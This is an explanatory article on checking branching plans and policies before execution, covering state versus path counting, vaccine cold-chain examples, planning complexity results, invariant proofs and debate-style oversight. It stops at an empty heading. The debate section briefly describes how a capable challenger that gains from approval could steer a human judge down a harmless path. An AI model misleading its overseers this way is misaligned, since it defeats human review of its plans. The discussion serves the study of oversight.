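# Checking plans that branch: how contingent plans and policies can be verified before they are carried out

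## What a branching plan is and what it means to check one

In a branching plan, later actions depend on what people or instruments observe while the plan is under way. For example, a doctor may plan to start one drug and switch to another if a blood test comes back high. Computer scientists study such plans in automated planning, the area of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out courses of action. Programs that put conditions into their plans date from the mid-1970s. Whoever approves a branching plan before it runs approves every course of action it contains, including those that nobody expects to need. The amount of work needed to check the plan depends on what the reviewer counts, and the check is useful only if the list of possible events it relies on is good.

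### Terms and a running example

A linear plan is a fixed sequence of actions. A contingent plan has branch points, where the next action depends on what has been observed. A branch is what the plan prescribes after one particular outcome at a branch point, and a path is one complete execution of the plan. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) defines a contingent plan as a tree whose nodes carry actions and whose edges carry observations, so a path runs from the root to a leaf. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation it covers, whether or not anyone has written out the branches.

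Suppose a medicine has to stay refrigerated between a factory and a clinic. It passes through ten checkpoints, and at each one a worker finds the box either cold or warm. The linear plan is to send the box on ten times and then hand it over. A contingent plan might be to send a cold box straight on and to repack a warm one with fresh coolant first. "Checkpoint 4, warm" is a state, a description of the situation at one moment, and many different paths can lead to it. The model is the description of possible states, actions and outcomes against which a reviewer checks the plan. Here it includes ten checkpoints, two readings and the few things a worker can do with a box, but not road accidents or theft.

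Even the linear plan can lead to more than one sequence of states. In *Conditional planning*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, a plan made without observations is a plain sequence of actions, but the resulting states can differ because an action can have several possible effects and the starting situation can vary. Under the linear plan, the box can still go through any combination of cold and warm, and the workers do the same thing in every case. Branches are a way to respond to uncertainty that is already present in the linear plan.

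### Counting paths and counting states

With two possible readings at each of ten checkpoints, the medicine has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) notes that a branching plan can be very large without being long. This plan is an example, because nobody carrying it out passes more than ten checkpoints. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each path needs about 34 hours. But there are only 22 states (a start, two per checkpoint and an end), which take 44 minutes at the same pace. Doubling the journey to 20 checkpoints gives 1,048,576 paths, or about four years of reading without a break, but only 42 states, or 84 minutes of reading.

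Software engineers have worried about the same arithmetic for half a century. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) imagined a 50-line program made up of 25 consecutive "if–then" instructions. It could have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths, and he expected testers to try only a small percentage of them. Testing every path at two minutes each would take about 128 years.

Why should 22 checks be enough to cover 1,024 paths? At each state the reviewer asks whether the plan's action is acceptable there, and whether every outcome that the model allows leads to another state on the list. If the answer is yes both times for all 22 states, no path can stray outside what the reviewer has approved, because a path is nothing more than a walk from one of these states to the next. (A condition that survives every such step is an invariant.)

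Planning programs exploit the same overlap between paths. *Planning for Contingencies* gives the example of a guest who must give a toast at a dinner and may have to take a different road there because of traffic. The choice of road doesn't affect the toast, so the two branches can rejoin at the restaurant. This shortens the plan, although the merging methods the paper considers complicate the planning itself. Komarnitsky and Shani (2016), in *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning*, built a program that looks for places where branches can rejoin. When it reaches a new situation, it searches for an earlier one whose plan would also work here, and if it finds one, it links to that plan instead of growing a new branch. For the old plan to qualify, every fact it relies on must be known now, every fact it was going to find out must still be unknown, and the conclusions to be drawn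 from its observations must still follow. Their efficient version of this test works only when the hidden facts never change during the plan, which rules out a problem such as a medicine that may be spoiling inside its box.

A planner can also reduce the number of paths by branching less. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) describes a search for the best plan with at most *k* branch points on any one path. With a limit of three, the medicine plan has at most eight sequences of instructions, which a reviewer can read in 16 minutes. But on any one journey, the workers then act on only three readings and ignore the other seven.

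### When the present state is enough

Checking states instead of paths is sound only if the right action depends on the present state and not on the whole history. Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, describe policies based on the state and policies based on the history. If the person or program acting can observe the state accurately, and what happens next depends only on that state (the Markov assumption), the present observation is enough to choose well. A policy based on the history needs an action for every possible sequence of past actions and observations, and their number grows exponentially. In the medicine example, it would need 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries across the ten checkpoints, compared with 20 for a policy based on the state.

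Real vaccines do not meet this condition if the state is just "cold" or "warm", because heat damage adds up over a journey. The World Health Organization (WHO) standard for storing and moving them is 2–8 °C. Kartoglu and Milstien (2014), in *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain*, object to ordinary thermometers because they show only the current temperature, so a health worker who sees a reading in the right range may wrongly conclude that the vaccine is safe. A box that is cold at checkpoint 9 after eight warm readings differs from one that has been cold all the way, and the two need different actions.

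The reviewer can still avoid reading all 1,024 paths by putting more into the state. If each state records the checkpoint, the current reading and the number of warm readings so far, there are 112 states instead of 22, and the review takes 3 hours and 44 minutes. For 20 checkpoints there are 422 states, which take about 14 hours to review, compared with four years for reading every path. Vaccine makers do something similar with a sticker. According to WHO's *Vaccine vial monitor (VVM)* (2021), the sticker changes colour with cumulative heat, so health workers can see whether a vial has passed a pre-set limit. They don't need a log of the vial's journey, because the part of its history that matters for heat is on the label.

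It does not help with cold. *Using freeze-preventive cold boxes in rural Nepal* notes that no vial-level indicator exists for freezing, which can irreversibly damage many common vaccines. A summary can hide this kind of damage. In *Vaccine Cold Chain Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal*, Gautam, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2026) sent temperature loggers with vaccine shipments and calculated each route's mean kinetic temperature, a single figure for heat exposure that gives more weight to higher temperatures. On one route in winter it was 5.6 °C, comfortably within the standard, although the logger had recorded −12.1 °C at one point. A reviewer who used that average as the state would treat a vaccine that may have frozen the same as one that had not. The state must therefore be chosen so that whenever two histories end in the same state, the same actions are right after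 both.

When nobody can observe the state directly, the best available substitute is a set of probabilities over the possible states. In Boutilier and Poole's example, a robot checks whether somebody wants coffee. The check comes back "yes" 80% of the time if the person wants coffee and 10% of the time if not. Starting from even odds, one "yes" raises the probability that the person wants coffee to about 89%, and a "no" after that lowers it to 64%. A "no" followed by a "yes" also gives 64%, so the robot can forget the order of the answers and keep only the current probability. Planning researchers call such a distribution over states a belief, and *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) treats deciding from the belief and deciding from the full history as equivalent. But a probability can take infinitely many values, so the reviewer no longer has a list of 22 or 112 rows to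 work through.

### How a plan differs from a chain of inference

A reader checks a chain of inference one step at a time against fixed premises, so ten inferences need ten checks. If line 8 of a derivation follows from lines 3 and 7, nothing that happens later can make that step wrong.

Whether an action in a plan is right depends on the state in which someone takes it. Repacking the box with fresh ice is sensible when the medicine is warm but may ruin medicine that is already close to freezing. Planning researchers build this into their definitions. In Komarnitsky and Shani's notation, every action has preconditions, and its result is undefined in any state that does not satisfy them. The reviewer therefore has to find every state in which the plan could call for a given action and judge the action in each one.

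A proof by cases also branches, dividing a problem into several situations and treating each one separately. McCabe's paper uses a short one to show that a program with a jump into the middle of a loop must also contain some other irregular jump. He sorts such programs by whether the jump comes from before the loop, after it or a point independent of it, and finds a second irregular jump each time. The proof holds only if these cases are exhaustive. The author has to give a reason to believe they are, and the reader can check that reason on paper because the definitions fix what a program and a loop are.

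The cases of a plan come from the world, which nobody has defined. Calling everything that is not warm "cold" makes the medicine's two readings cover every case, but the action for "cold" is then wrong for a frozen box, which the worker sends on. Plans also differ from proofs in that one failed case invalidates a whole proof, whereas people carry out plans with known bad branches every day, provided that those branches are unlikely enough or the alternatives are worse.

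### Four questions a reviewer can ask

"Is this plan safe?" can mean at least four different things, and answering one may not help answer the others. From here on, we assume that three warm readings spoil the medicine.

A reviewer may want to know whether every path is acceptable. *Conditional planning* separates states from which an action may reach a desired set of states from those in which it is certain to. If an action in state *b* may lead to *a* or to *c*, reaching *a* from *b* is possible but not certain. To check a whole plan for certainty, the reviewer can work backwards from the acceptable endings, adding every state in which the plan's action leads only to those endings, then every state in which it leads only to the enlarged set, and so on until the set includes the start of the plan or no more states qualify. The plan that always sends the box onward fails this check. With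 an added instruction to throw the medicine away at the third warm reading, it passes if "acceptable" means that no patient receives spoiled medicine, but fails if "acceptable" means that the clinic receives some medicine. Machine proofs can settle such questions for every path of a model, and theorems establish how much computation this takes in the worst cases. Testing can refute the claim that every path is acceptable by finding one bad path, but even a thousand good paths do not prove it. Experiments on human reviewers show how much of this checking people manage in practice.

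The number of bad paths is a poor guide to how probable a bad path is. Of the 1,024 paths, 968 contain at least three warm readings, which is almost 95%. Yet if each reading independently has a 1% chance of being warm, the chance of a spoiled box is only about 1 in 8,800. If the warm readings all come from one cause, such as a cooling unit that is broken for the whole journey in 1% of cases, the chance rises to 1 in 100. Successive temperatures do tend to be similar in practice. Gautam and colleagues treat successive readings on a route as correlated, and at one storage point in winter the vaccine spent 91% of its monitored time below 2 °C. Tests that sample paths as often as they would occur in use can estimate the probability of failure, but if the model used for sampling has the wrong correlations, the estimate will be precise but misleading.

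After a failure, people usually want to know whether anyone could have avoided it. A fault is a decision that can take the system from a state where failure can certainly be avoided to one where avoiding it can't be guaranteed. Suppose a box arrives at checkpoint 6 with two warm readings. Checkpoint 6 has the only reliable cold room on the route, and holding the box there for the next refrigerated truck would guarantee safe delivery. Sending it on at once is a fault, even if the remaining readings are all cold. If the third warm reading comes at checkpoint 8, the failure shows up there, although the worker at checkpoint 8 did nothing wrong. If no choice at any checkpoint could have guaranteed a good delivery, there was no fault in this sense, even if the delivery failed. Automated analysis can look for faults in a model before the plan is carried out, and accident investigators look for them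 afterwards.

Faults are a particular worry when there is no complete plan to review. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* treats complete contingent plans as prohibitively large for problems of practical interest, so it has the program plan as it goes along. Komarnitsky and Shani warn that such a program may make an early decision from which it cannot recover. In 2016 they knew of no program of this type that was both sound and complete for problems with dead ends. In these cases, a reviewer can approve in advance only the program that will choose the actions, which is a policy whose branches have not been written out.

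All of these questions assume that the model's list of outcomes is complete. Reviewers cannot test that assumption by analysing the model itself. They need evidence from reports of failures and from organisations that have used a branching procedure long enough to learn what it leaves out. A planner more capable than its reviewer causes the most trouble here, because it may know of outcomes that the reviewer's model does not contain.

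### Unreviewed branches and unmodelled outcomes

An unreviewed branch is one that the model contains but nobody has examined. If a reviewer tried to read the million paths through 20 checkpoints one by one, most would remain unreviewed. More labour, a faster computer or a better way of grouping paths into states can solve this problem. An unmodelled outcome can happen in the world but is missing from the model, so more labour of the same sort won't find it. A reviewer who spent the full four years reading those paths would never come across a frozen box, because the model doesn't include that outcome.

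A model can sometimes leave things out without harm. *Conditional planning* describes a robot that throws basketballs, whose designers cannot describe the ball and the robot's hands exactly enough to predict every throw, and a robot that serves coffee, whose designers could model the habits of each member of the laboratory but would gain little by it. Both models omit the causes but include the possible outcomes, such as a missed throw or a request for coffee. Similarly, the medicine plan does not need to include why a box has warmed up, as long as "warm" is on the list and the response is right whatever the cause.

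Freezing was missing in the more serious way. Kartoglu and Milstien recount that the original problem with vaccine transport was keeping vaccines cold enough, and most training focused on that. People in the field realised that freezing was more of a threat only in the 10 to 15 years before the two wrote, in 2014. Part of the evidence was tetanus in infants whose mothers had received enough doses at the right times, which led to the discovery that the vaccine had often frozen in transit. One review they cite found that, in studies covering every stage of distribution, 75 to 100% of shipments had been exposed to freezing temperatures, though such exposure does not always freeze the vaccine. In Nepal in 2025, Gautam and colleagues recorded 272.5 hours below 2 °C and 155 hours above 8 °C, so a plan that included checks only for warmth would have missed the more common problem.

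Their study found other events that a choice between "cold" and "warm" does not allow for. On one route both the main logger and its backup failed, and the data could not be recovered. One leg that should have taken about five hours took more than two days. At one health post in summer the vaccine spent 40.5 of its 71.5 monitored hours below 2 °C and another 9 hours above 8 °C. A box with no reading matches no branch, but a fallback rule such as "stop and ask" can deal with it. A box that has been both too cold and too warm matches two branches at once, and *Conditional planning* leaves the result of carrying out the plan undefined in that case. A frozen box matches "cold", so the worker sends it on without triggering a fallback rule.

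Freezing is easy to add to the model once somebody knows about it. With three possible readings, the ten-checkpoint journey has 59,049 paths but only 32 states, and the review takes 64 minutes instead of 44.

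## Theorems on the cost of finding, storing and checking a branching plan

Adding a third reading to the medicine plan took little extra work, but adding an independent yes-or-no fact, such as whether the seal on the box is intact, doubles the number of states. Adding 20 such facts multiplies it by about a million. Computer scientists have proved how the time and memory needed for planning grow with the number of facts. These requirements depend on whether the task is to find a plan, store it or check one that somebody else has supplied.

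### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory a computer needs in the worst case grows with the length of the problem's description. In planning, the description usually lists facts that can be true or false, the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their possible effects. Because each state is a combination of these facts, a one-page description with thirty of them can define more than a billion states.

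Problems in the class P can be solved in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. For problems in NP, a computer can confirm a proposed solution in polynomial time but may take much longer to find one. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount, although a program may run for exponentially long by reusing the same memory. EXP (or EXPTIME) allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. In 2-EXP, the exponent in the running time may itself grow exponentially. Each of these classes contains all the ones before it.

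A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk point out in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that EXP-complete problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the same of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

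### Finding a plan

*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed a set of results on how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is certain to reach its goal. The results below are for a problem with *n* yes-or-no facts.

| Situation | Form of the plan | What the search works through | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known start, every action has one definite effect | Linear | up to 2ⁿ states | PSPACE-complete |
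| Uncertainty, nothing observable | Linear | up to 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Uncertainty, everything observable | Branching | up to 2ⁿ states | EXP-complete |
| Uncertainty, some facts observable | Branching | up to 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states | 2-EXP-complete |

Even a linear plan without any uncertainty can be too long to write down. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, use a problem that amounts to a row of switches, all off at the start. The first switch can flip at any time, but any other switch can flip only when the one just before it is on and all earlier ones are off. The goal is to have only the last switch on. With 30 switches, this takes 2³⁰ − 1 flips, or more than a billion. A program needs little memory to decide whether such a plan exists, because it never has to hold the whole plan at once.

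When nothing is observable, the plan is linear because it has nothing to branch on. Haslum and Jonsson proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that finding such a plan is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it in a higher class than finding a branching plan when everything is observable. A planner with full observation can choose an action for each state separately, whereas one fixed sequence has to work for every state the system might be in. The search for that sequence must therefore keep track of the set of possible states after each action.

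Partial observation combines this difficulty with branching. Mastermind, an example in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006), shows why. One player picks a secret code of four colours from six, and the other makes guesses and is told how many colours are in the right place and how many are right but in the wrong place. Each answer rules out some of the 1,296 possible codes, and the next guess should depend on which codes remain. A player who considered only the most likely code could not tell which guess best separates it from the others. The set of remaining possibilities matters even more in plans where actions can do damage, because an action is acceptable only if it is acceptable in every state that the observations have not ruled out.

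Rintanen's upper bound comes from treating each such set as a single state and then planning as though everything were observable. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states but about 10³⁰⁸ sets of states. He also proved that no method can avoid growth of this kind in the worst case.

The result improves if all the uncertainty is about the starting situation and every action has a definite effect, as in Mastermind, where the code never changes. Each code follows exactly one branch of the strategy, so the numbers of remaining codes across all branches never add up to more than 1,296. Rintanen used this fact to show that partially observable problems with definite effects are only EXPSPACE-complete.

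All of these results concern plans that must be certain to succeed, so the exact probabilities do not matter. Rintanen cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a plan that succeeds with a probability of at least, say, 90%, when there is no observation and no limit on the plan's length. A longer plan might always do slightly better, and there is no general point at which the search can stop.

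### Limiting the number of branches

A limit on branch points makes a plan quicker to read, but it can make the plan harder to find. Between branch points the plan has to proceed without using observations, so the search again has to deal with sets of possible states. Bonet proved that when everything is observable, deciding whether a plan with at most *k* branch points exists is EXPSPACE-complete. Without the limit the problem is EXP-complete, and EXP is probably a smaller class than EXPSPACE.

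A small version of Mastermind, with three positions and three colours, can still be solved under the limit on branching. Bonet gives three guesses, all fixed in advance, whose answers together identify any of the 27 codes. Other problems have no solution without branches, and showing this may take a great deal of search.

With partial observation and goals that refer to knowledge, such as "the player knows the code", the problem with limited branching is complete for 2EXPSPACE, which allows doubly exponential memory. These results apply when plans may be very long. If the number of steps may grow only polynomially, all the problems Bonet considers are in PSPACE. Organisations that limit branches to help the people using a procedure mostly deal with short procedures, so the higher classes are not their main concern.

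### Checking a plan that somebody else has found

Littman and colleagues compare how much computation it takes to find a plan with how much it takes to evaluate a given one. In their example, a person making a sandcastle can dig a moat or build the castle. Digging succeeds half the time. Building succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't.

A linear plan to dig twice and then build produces a moat with probability 3/4, so its chance of success is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 43.75%. A branching plan that digs until a moat appears, but at most three times, succeeds 46.875% of the time and needs only 1.75 digs on average. A reviewer can evaluate either plan without listing its paths by pairing each step of the plan with each state of the beach and passing the probabilities forward from one pair to the next.

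The time and memory needed to find, store and check a branching plan depend on how the problem describes its states. Littman and colleagues consider plans no larger than the problem description and ask whether the chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Every entry in this table is a completeness result.

| Plan | Checking, states listed one by one | Finding, states listed one by one | Checking, states described by facts | Finding, states described by facts |
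|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, or branching without loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| With loops | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |

PL is a class inside P whose problems can also be solved quickly on parallel computers. So if all the states are listed, checking a plan is easy and finding one is probably hard. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of the possible assignments of true and false to a logical formula's variables make it true. The number of assignments can be exponential in the length of the formula. NP^PP adds guessing a good plan before doing a check of that kind.

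For plans with loops described by facts, checking a plan is in the same complexity class as finding one. A short loop can run for exponentially many steps, so checking it can take a long time. A program looking for a short plan can try each candidate in turn and reuse the same memory, so the search needs little more memory than a single check.

In *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, Saribatur and Eiter (2016) study policies that repeatedly choose a target and call a separate program to work out how to reach it. In their example, a robot searches a grid for a missing person by always going to the farthest reachable point it can see. On a 3 × 3 grid, the robot finds the person in some layouts, but in another it goes back and forth between two corners forever. Although the rule fits in one sentence, reading it is not enough to identify the layout in which it fails.

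They show that a program can check, using polynomial memory, whether such a policy always reaches its main goal. The program looks for a run that never reaches the goal, remembering only the current state and the number of steps taken. A run with more steps than there are states must have repeated a state, so it can continue forever without reaching the goal. The result assumes that the program can efficiently work out the effects of an action and that the plans for reaching each target are short. Finding a policy from scratch is EXP-complete even with full observation, so checking one is probably easier, but the known methods for checking can still take exponential time.

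### Why counting states does not rescue large problems

Checking states instead of paths saves a lot of work only if the algorithm takes advantage of it. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) found that TarjanSafe, a successful existing algorithm, sometimes fails to do this. TarjanSafe decides whether a state is safe, meaning that some policy starting there is certain to avoid failure. Its answers can also be used to find any faults in a policy.

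TarjanSafe follows one possible course of events to its end before trying another. It marks the states in a loop as safe only after it has explored the whole loop. Schmalz and Jain built a problem with a start, *d* layers of two states each, and an end that leads back to the start. The whole problem is a single loop, so the algorithm cannot mark any state as safe until it has finished. Each time it reaches a state by a new route, it explores everything beyond that state again, so it follows 2^*d* paths through 2*d* + 2 states. With 20 layers, that is 1,048,576 paths through 42 states, the same numbers as for the medicine's 20 checkpoints.

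The alternative is to work backwards from failure:

1. Mark every state that counts as a failure as unsafe.
2. Mark an action as unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is an unsafe state.
3. Mark a state as unsafe if every action available there is unsafe.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

If the starting state is still unmarked, a safe policy exists. The algorithm processes each unsafe state only once, so its running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions (combinations of a state, an action and an outcome). The 20-layer problem has at most 84 transitions.

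This is linear in the size of the list of transitions, but nobody can write out that list for a large problem. Schmalz and Jain's tests included problems with up to 80 whole-number variables, each with a limit of 70. If each variable can take 70 values, there are about 10¹⁴⁷ states. The backward method ran out of memory while listing the failures, before working back a single step. They also tried binary decision diagrams, which can represent a large set of states compactly, but the diagrams grew too large after a few steps.

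The paper's own algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy, looks for places where it is unsafe and changes only those. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states and transitions. In the best case it examines only the states that a small safe policy can reach. Although the test problems had enormous numbers of states, iPI settled nearly every question within a second, because there was often a safe policy that stayed within a small part of the problem, or a short proof that none existed. In a problem based on the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly past obstacles indefinitely, iPI's advantage over TarjanSafe on safe states grew exponentially.

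The number of states a policy can reach may therefore matter more to a reviewer than the number in the model. A policy that keeps returning to the same few states is easier to check than one that can reach every state, even if both are safe.

### The dispute over universal plans

If planning takes too long during an emergency, one solution is to choose the actions in advance. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed universal plans, policies that cover every state in the model. The system carrying out such a plan observes the current state, takes the action listed for it and repeats the process.

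Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that almost all interesting universal plans would need an impossible amount of space. Jonsson and colleagues describe his case as a counting argument, which can be reconstructed in a simple form. With *n* yes-or-no facts and two possible actions, there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. A description of *s* bits can distinguish at most 2^*s* plans, so most plans need about 2ⁿ bits. For 30 facts that is 128 megabytes, which a computer can store but is too much for a reviewer to read. For 100 facts it is about 10³⁰ bits.

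Schoppers replied that real planning problems have structure that a plan can exploit. A thermostat's rule, for example, covers every temperature in one line. Most of the plans in the counting argument assign actions to states haphazardly, and nobody would want them. Jonsson and colleagues concluded that the exchange, although ingenious on both sides, had not settled the matter rigorously. The counting argument shows that most universal plans are large, but the useful ones might all be among the small exceptions.

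Bart Selman showed that universal plans of polynomial size cannot always produce the shortest route to the goal unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most researchers believe that its levels are all different. Jonsson and colleagues strengthened the result by no longer requiring the shortest route. They showed that, unless the hierarchy collapses, universal plans cannot always be small, quick to consult and certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable.

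Their proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems. For each number of variables, they construct one set of actions that can set each variable to true or false and then tick off the conditions that those values satisfy. The puzzles differ only in which conditions are already ticked at the start, so a universal plan for these actions would have to solve every puzzle of that size. If such plans were also small and fast, they would make it possible to solve an NP-complete problem quickly using a short piece of stored advice for each size, and earlier theorems show that this would make the hierarchy collapse. The actions are very simple and none of the puzzles needs a long solution, so the difficulty comes from requiring one plan to handle all of them.

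Giving up either small size or speed removes the obstacle. A huge lookup table can give its answer quickly. Alternatively, a small program can work out a new plan at every step and carry out only the first action, although each step may take exponential time. Jonsson and colleagues warn that the second approach may never reach the goal. Suppose a planner wants to achieve *p*, which it could do immediately, but there is also an irrelevant switch *q*. When *q* is on, it plans to turn *q* off and then achieve *p*. When *q* is off, it plans to turn *q* on and then achieve *p*. Both plans are correct, so checking each one would reveal no mistake, but a program that carries out only the first step before planning again will flip the switch forever. This can't happen if the planner always chooses a shortest plan, because each step then brings the goal one step closer.

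Another approach gives the plan access to random numbers. If every action can be reversed by some other action, a program that chooses actions at random will eventually reach any reachable goal. The program is small and each step is quick, but the number of steps can be exponential, and if the program stops before reaching the goal, it may wrongly report that the goal is unreachable.

Ginsberg was therefore right that no general method can compress all the universal plans people might want, but a particular problem may still have a compact plan, as Schoppers argued. A reviewer can look for the structure that makes a plan compact and ask whether it also gives a reason to believe the plan is safe.

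### Letting a challenger choose the path

Schmalz and Jain describe safety as a game in which one player chooses actions to avoid failure and the other chooses among the outcomes the model allows to cause it. A policy is safe if it avoids failure whatever the second player does. This suggests a way to check a plan without reading all of it. A challenger picks an outcome at each branch point, and a judge follows the plan along the resulting path. If each path has 20 branch points with two outcomes each, the judge examines 20 decisions instead of 1,048,576 paths. The judge will see a bad path if the plan contains one and the challenger knows where it is, and a plan with no bad path will always pass.

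Christos Papadimitriou's 1985 paper *Games against Nature* studied games in which the opponent chooses at random, and showed that deciding whether a player has a good enough strategy is PSPACE-complete. Littman's *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* showed that planning under uncertainty is also PSPACE-complete when plans take a polynomial number of steps. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the idea of a challenger to supervising AI in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who follows a single line of argument through a much larger tree of possible ones. In their theoretical model, if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

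The judge has less work because the challenger has to find the bad path, which may be as hard as checking the whole plan. A challenger who picks outcomes at random is unlikely to find a rare bad path. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 paths is bad, it takes about 727,000 random challenges to have an even chance of finding it. A capable challenger who would gain from the plan's approval may steer the judge down a harmless path. In either case, the judge sees the plan succeed, just as if it were safe.

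The person or program defending the plan must also commit to it beforehand. Otherwise the defender can make up a good response to whichever outcome the challenger picks, without having a plan that handles the others. Rintanen uses a related idea in his proof about planning without observation. He builds a planning problem that simulates a computer with exponentially many memory cells but tracks only one of them, which is selected at the start and hidden from the plan. A plan that misstates the contents of any cell will fail if that cell is the selected one. Since a valid plan has to succeed whichever cell is selected, it has to be right about all of them. A judge who follows only one path does not get this guarantee, because the plan has only had to succeed once.

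The path must be short enough for the judge to follow and must end in something the judge can recognise as a success or a failure. The only path in the problem with 30 switches has more than a billion steps. The challenger is also restricted to outcomes in the model. A challenger who knows of an outcome the model leaves out can help only if the rules allow objections to the model itself. The judge must then decide whether that outcome is possible, and cannot do so by following the plan.

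### The limits of worst-case theorems

A worst-case theorem proves that some problems of a given kind are hard, but the reviewer's problem may not be one of them. Rintanen's hardest cases are planning problems constructed to imitate a computer, and a hospital protocol or delivery schedule may look nothing like them. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they are of little use in judging a plan with 22 states. They don't provide a reliable way to recognise an easy problem either. When Jonsson and colleagues compared their randomised planner with the established planner Graphplan, neither was consistently faster, and no single feature of a problem reliably predicted how well the randomised planner would do.

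Some guarantees also depend on easily overlooked assumptions. Rintanen counts a plan that throws a die until it shows a six as certain to succeed, because each throw has some chance of success. By the same reasoning, a plan that restarts a machine until it works is certain to succeed if every restart in the model might work. But if a broken part causes all the failures, the plan will restart the machine forever, even though the theorem is true of the model.

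The theorems apply to a given model, so they cannot show whether its list of outcomes is complete. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so people who need a check to finish have a reason to leave facts out. This leaves fewer branches unreviewed, but some of those removed may still happen as outcomes missing from the model.

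## Machine proofs that cover every branch of a model

A proof can cover every branch of a plan without checking each state separately by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the policy preserves, whatever the outcome. If no failure state satisfies the condition, the policy can't reach one in the model. A computer can check such a proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the person or program that wrote the plan, though they still have to trust the model and the definition of failure.

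### A worked invariant

Suppose the medicine travels in a box that holds enough ice for 24 hours of cooling, with a gauge that shows how many whole hours are left. Each leg of the journey takes three, four or five hours. Only the factory and the even-numbered checkpoints have ice. If the gauge shows 11 hours or fewer at an even-numbered checkpoint, the worker refills the box to 24 hours and sends it on. Otherwise the worker sends it on without refilling it, as workers at odd-numbered checkpoints always do. The plan fails if a box ever arrives with no cooling left.

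With ten checkpoints between the factory and the clinic there are 11 legs, and so 3¹¹ = 177,147 paths. An obvious condition to try, "at least one hour of cooling is left", is true on every path but too weak for the proof. A box with three hours left at an odd-numbered checkpoint satisfies it, and a five-hour leg would then use up the ice. The plan never produces this case, but the condition does not rule it out.

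A stronger condition does include it: at least 2 hours are left at every even-numbered stop, and at least 7 at every odd-numbered one. Counting the factory as stop 0 and the clinic as stop 11, the proof goes as follows:

1. The box starts at stop 0 with 24 hours, which satisfies the condition.
2. At an even-numbered checkpoint with 2 to 11 hours left, the worker refills the box to 24. It reaches the next stop with 19 to 21 hours, which is at least 7.
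3. At an even-numbered stop with 12 hours or more, the worker sends the box on, and it arrives with at least 7.
4. At an odd-numbered checkpoint with 7 hours or more, the worker sends the box on, and it arrives with at least 2.
5. A box that satisfies the condition always has some cooling left, so it has not failed.

These five lines cover all 177,147 paths. With only the number of the last stop changed, they also cover a journey with 100 checkpoints, which has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ paths. A reviewer checking states one at a time would have to look at each gauge reading at each checkpoint, whereas line 2 covers ten readings at every even-numbered checkpoint at once.

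A failed line shows where to look for a mistake. Suppose the workers refill the box only at 9 hours or fewer. Line 3 must then cover a box that leaves with 10 hours and may arrive with 5, which breaks the condition. This plan really is unsafe, because if the first six legs take 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 hours, the box passes checkpoint 4 with 10 hours left and reaches checkpoint 6 with none. But a line can also fail when the plan is safe, as happened with the condition "at least one hour". Somebody then has to find a better condition, and in the worst case this is as hard as the theorems on checking plans suggest.

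### Proving that a plan arrives

The invariant would also hold if a worker never let the box leave the factory, so to prove that the medicine arrives, the reviewer needs a quantity that keeps changing in the right direction. Here, the number of legs left falls by one with every leg, however long the leg takes, so the box reaches the clinic after 11 legs. Planning researchers call a plan strong if it reaches its goal on every path the model allows.

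Now suppose that nobody may be at the clinic to open the door. The driver puts the box in a refrigerator outside and tries again every hour. A failed attempt leaves the state unchanged, so no quantity falls on every outcome and the plan isn't strong. It is still strong cyclic, which means that from every state the plan can reach, some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal. To check this, a program can list the states the plan can reach, work backwards from the goal through every step that might lead there, and see whether this backward search missed any state on the list.

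A strong cyclic plan is certain to reach its goal only if the outcomes are fair, meaning that if the plan repeats an action forever, each possible outcome eventually occurs. Rintanen's die-throwing plan relies on this assumption, and the machine with a broken part violates it. Suppose somebody answers the clinic door 90% of the time, independently at each attempt. The chance that five attempts all fail is then 1 in 100,000, but this doesn't hold if the clinic has closed down. Before accepting a proof of success, a reviewer should therefore check whether it assumes fairness and, if so, what could make the same attempt fail every time.

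### Checking an agent's plan before it acts

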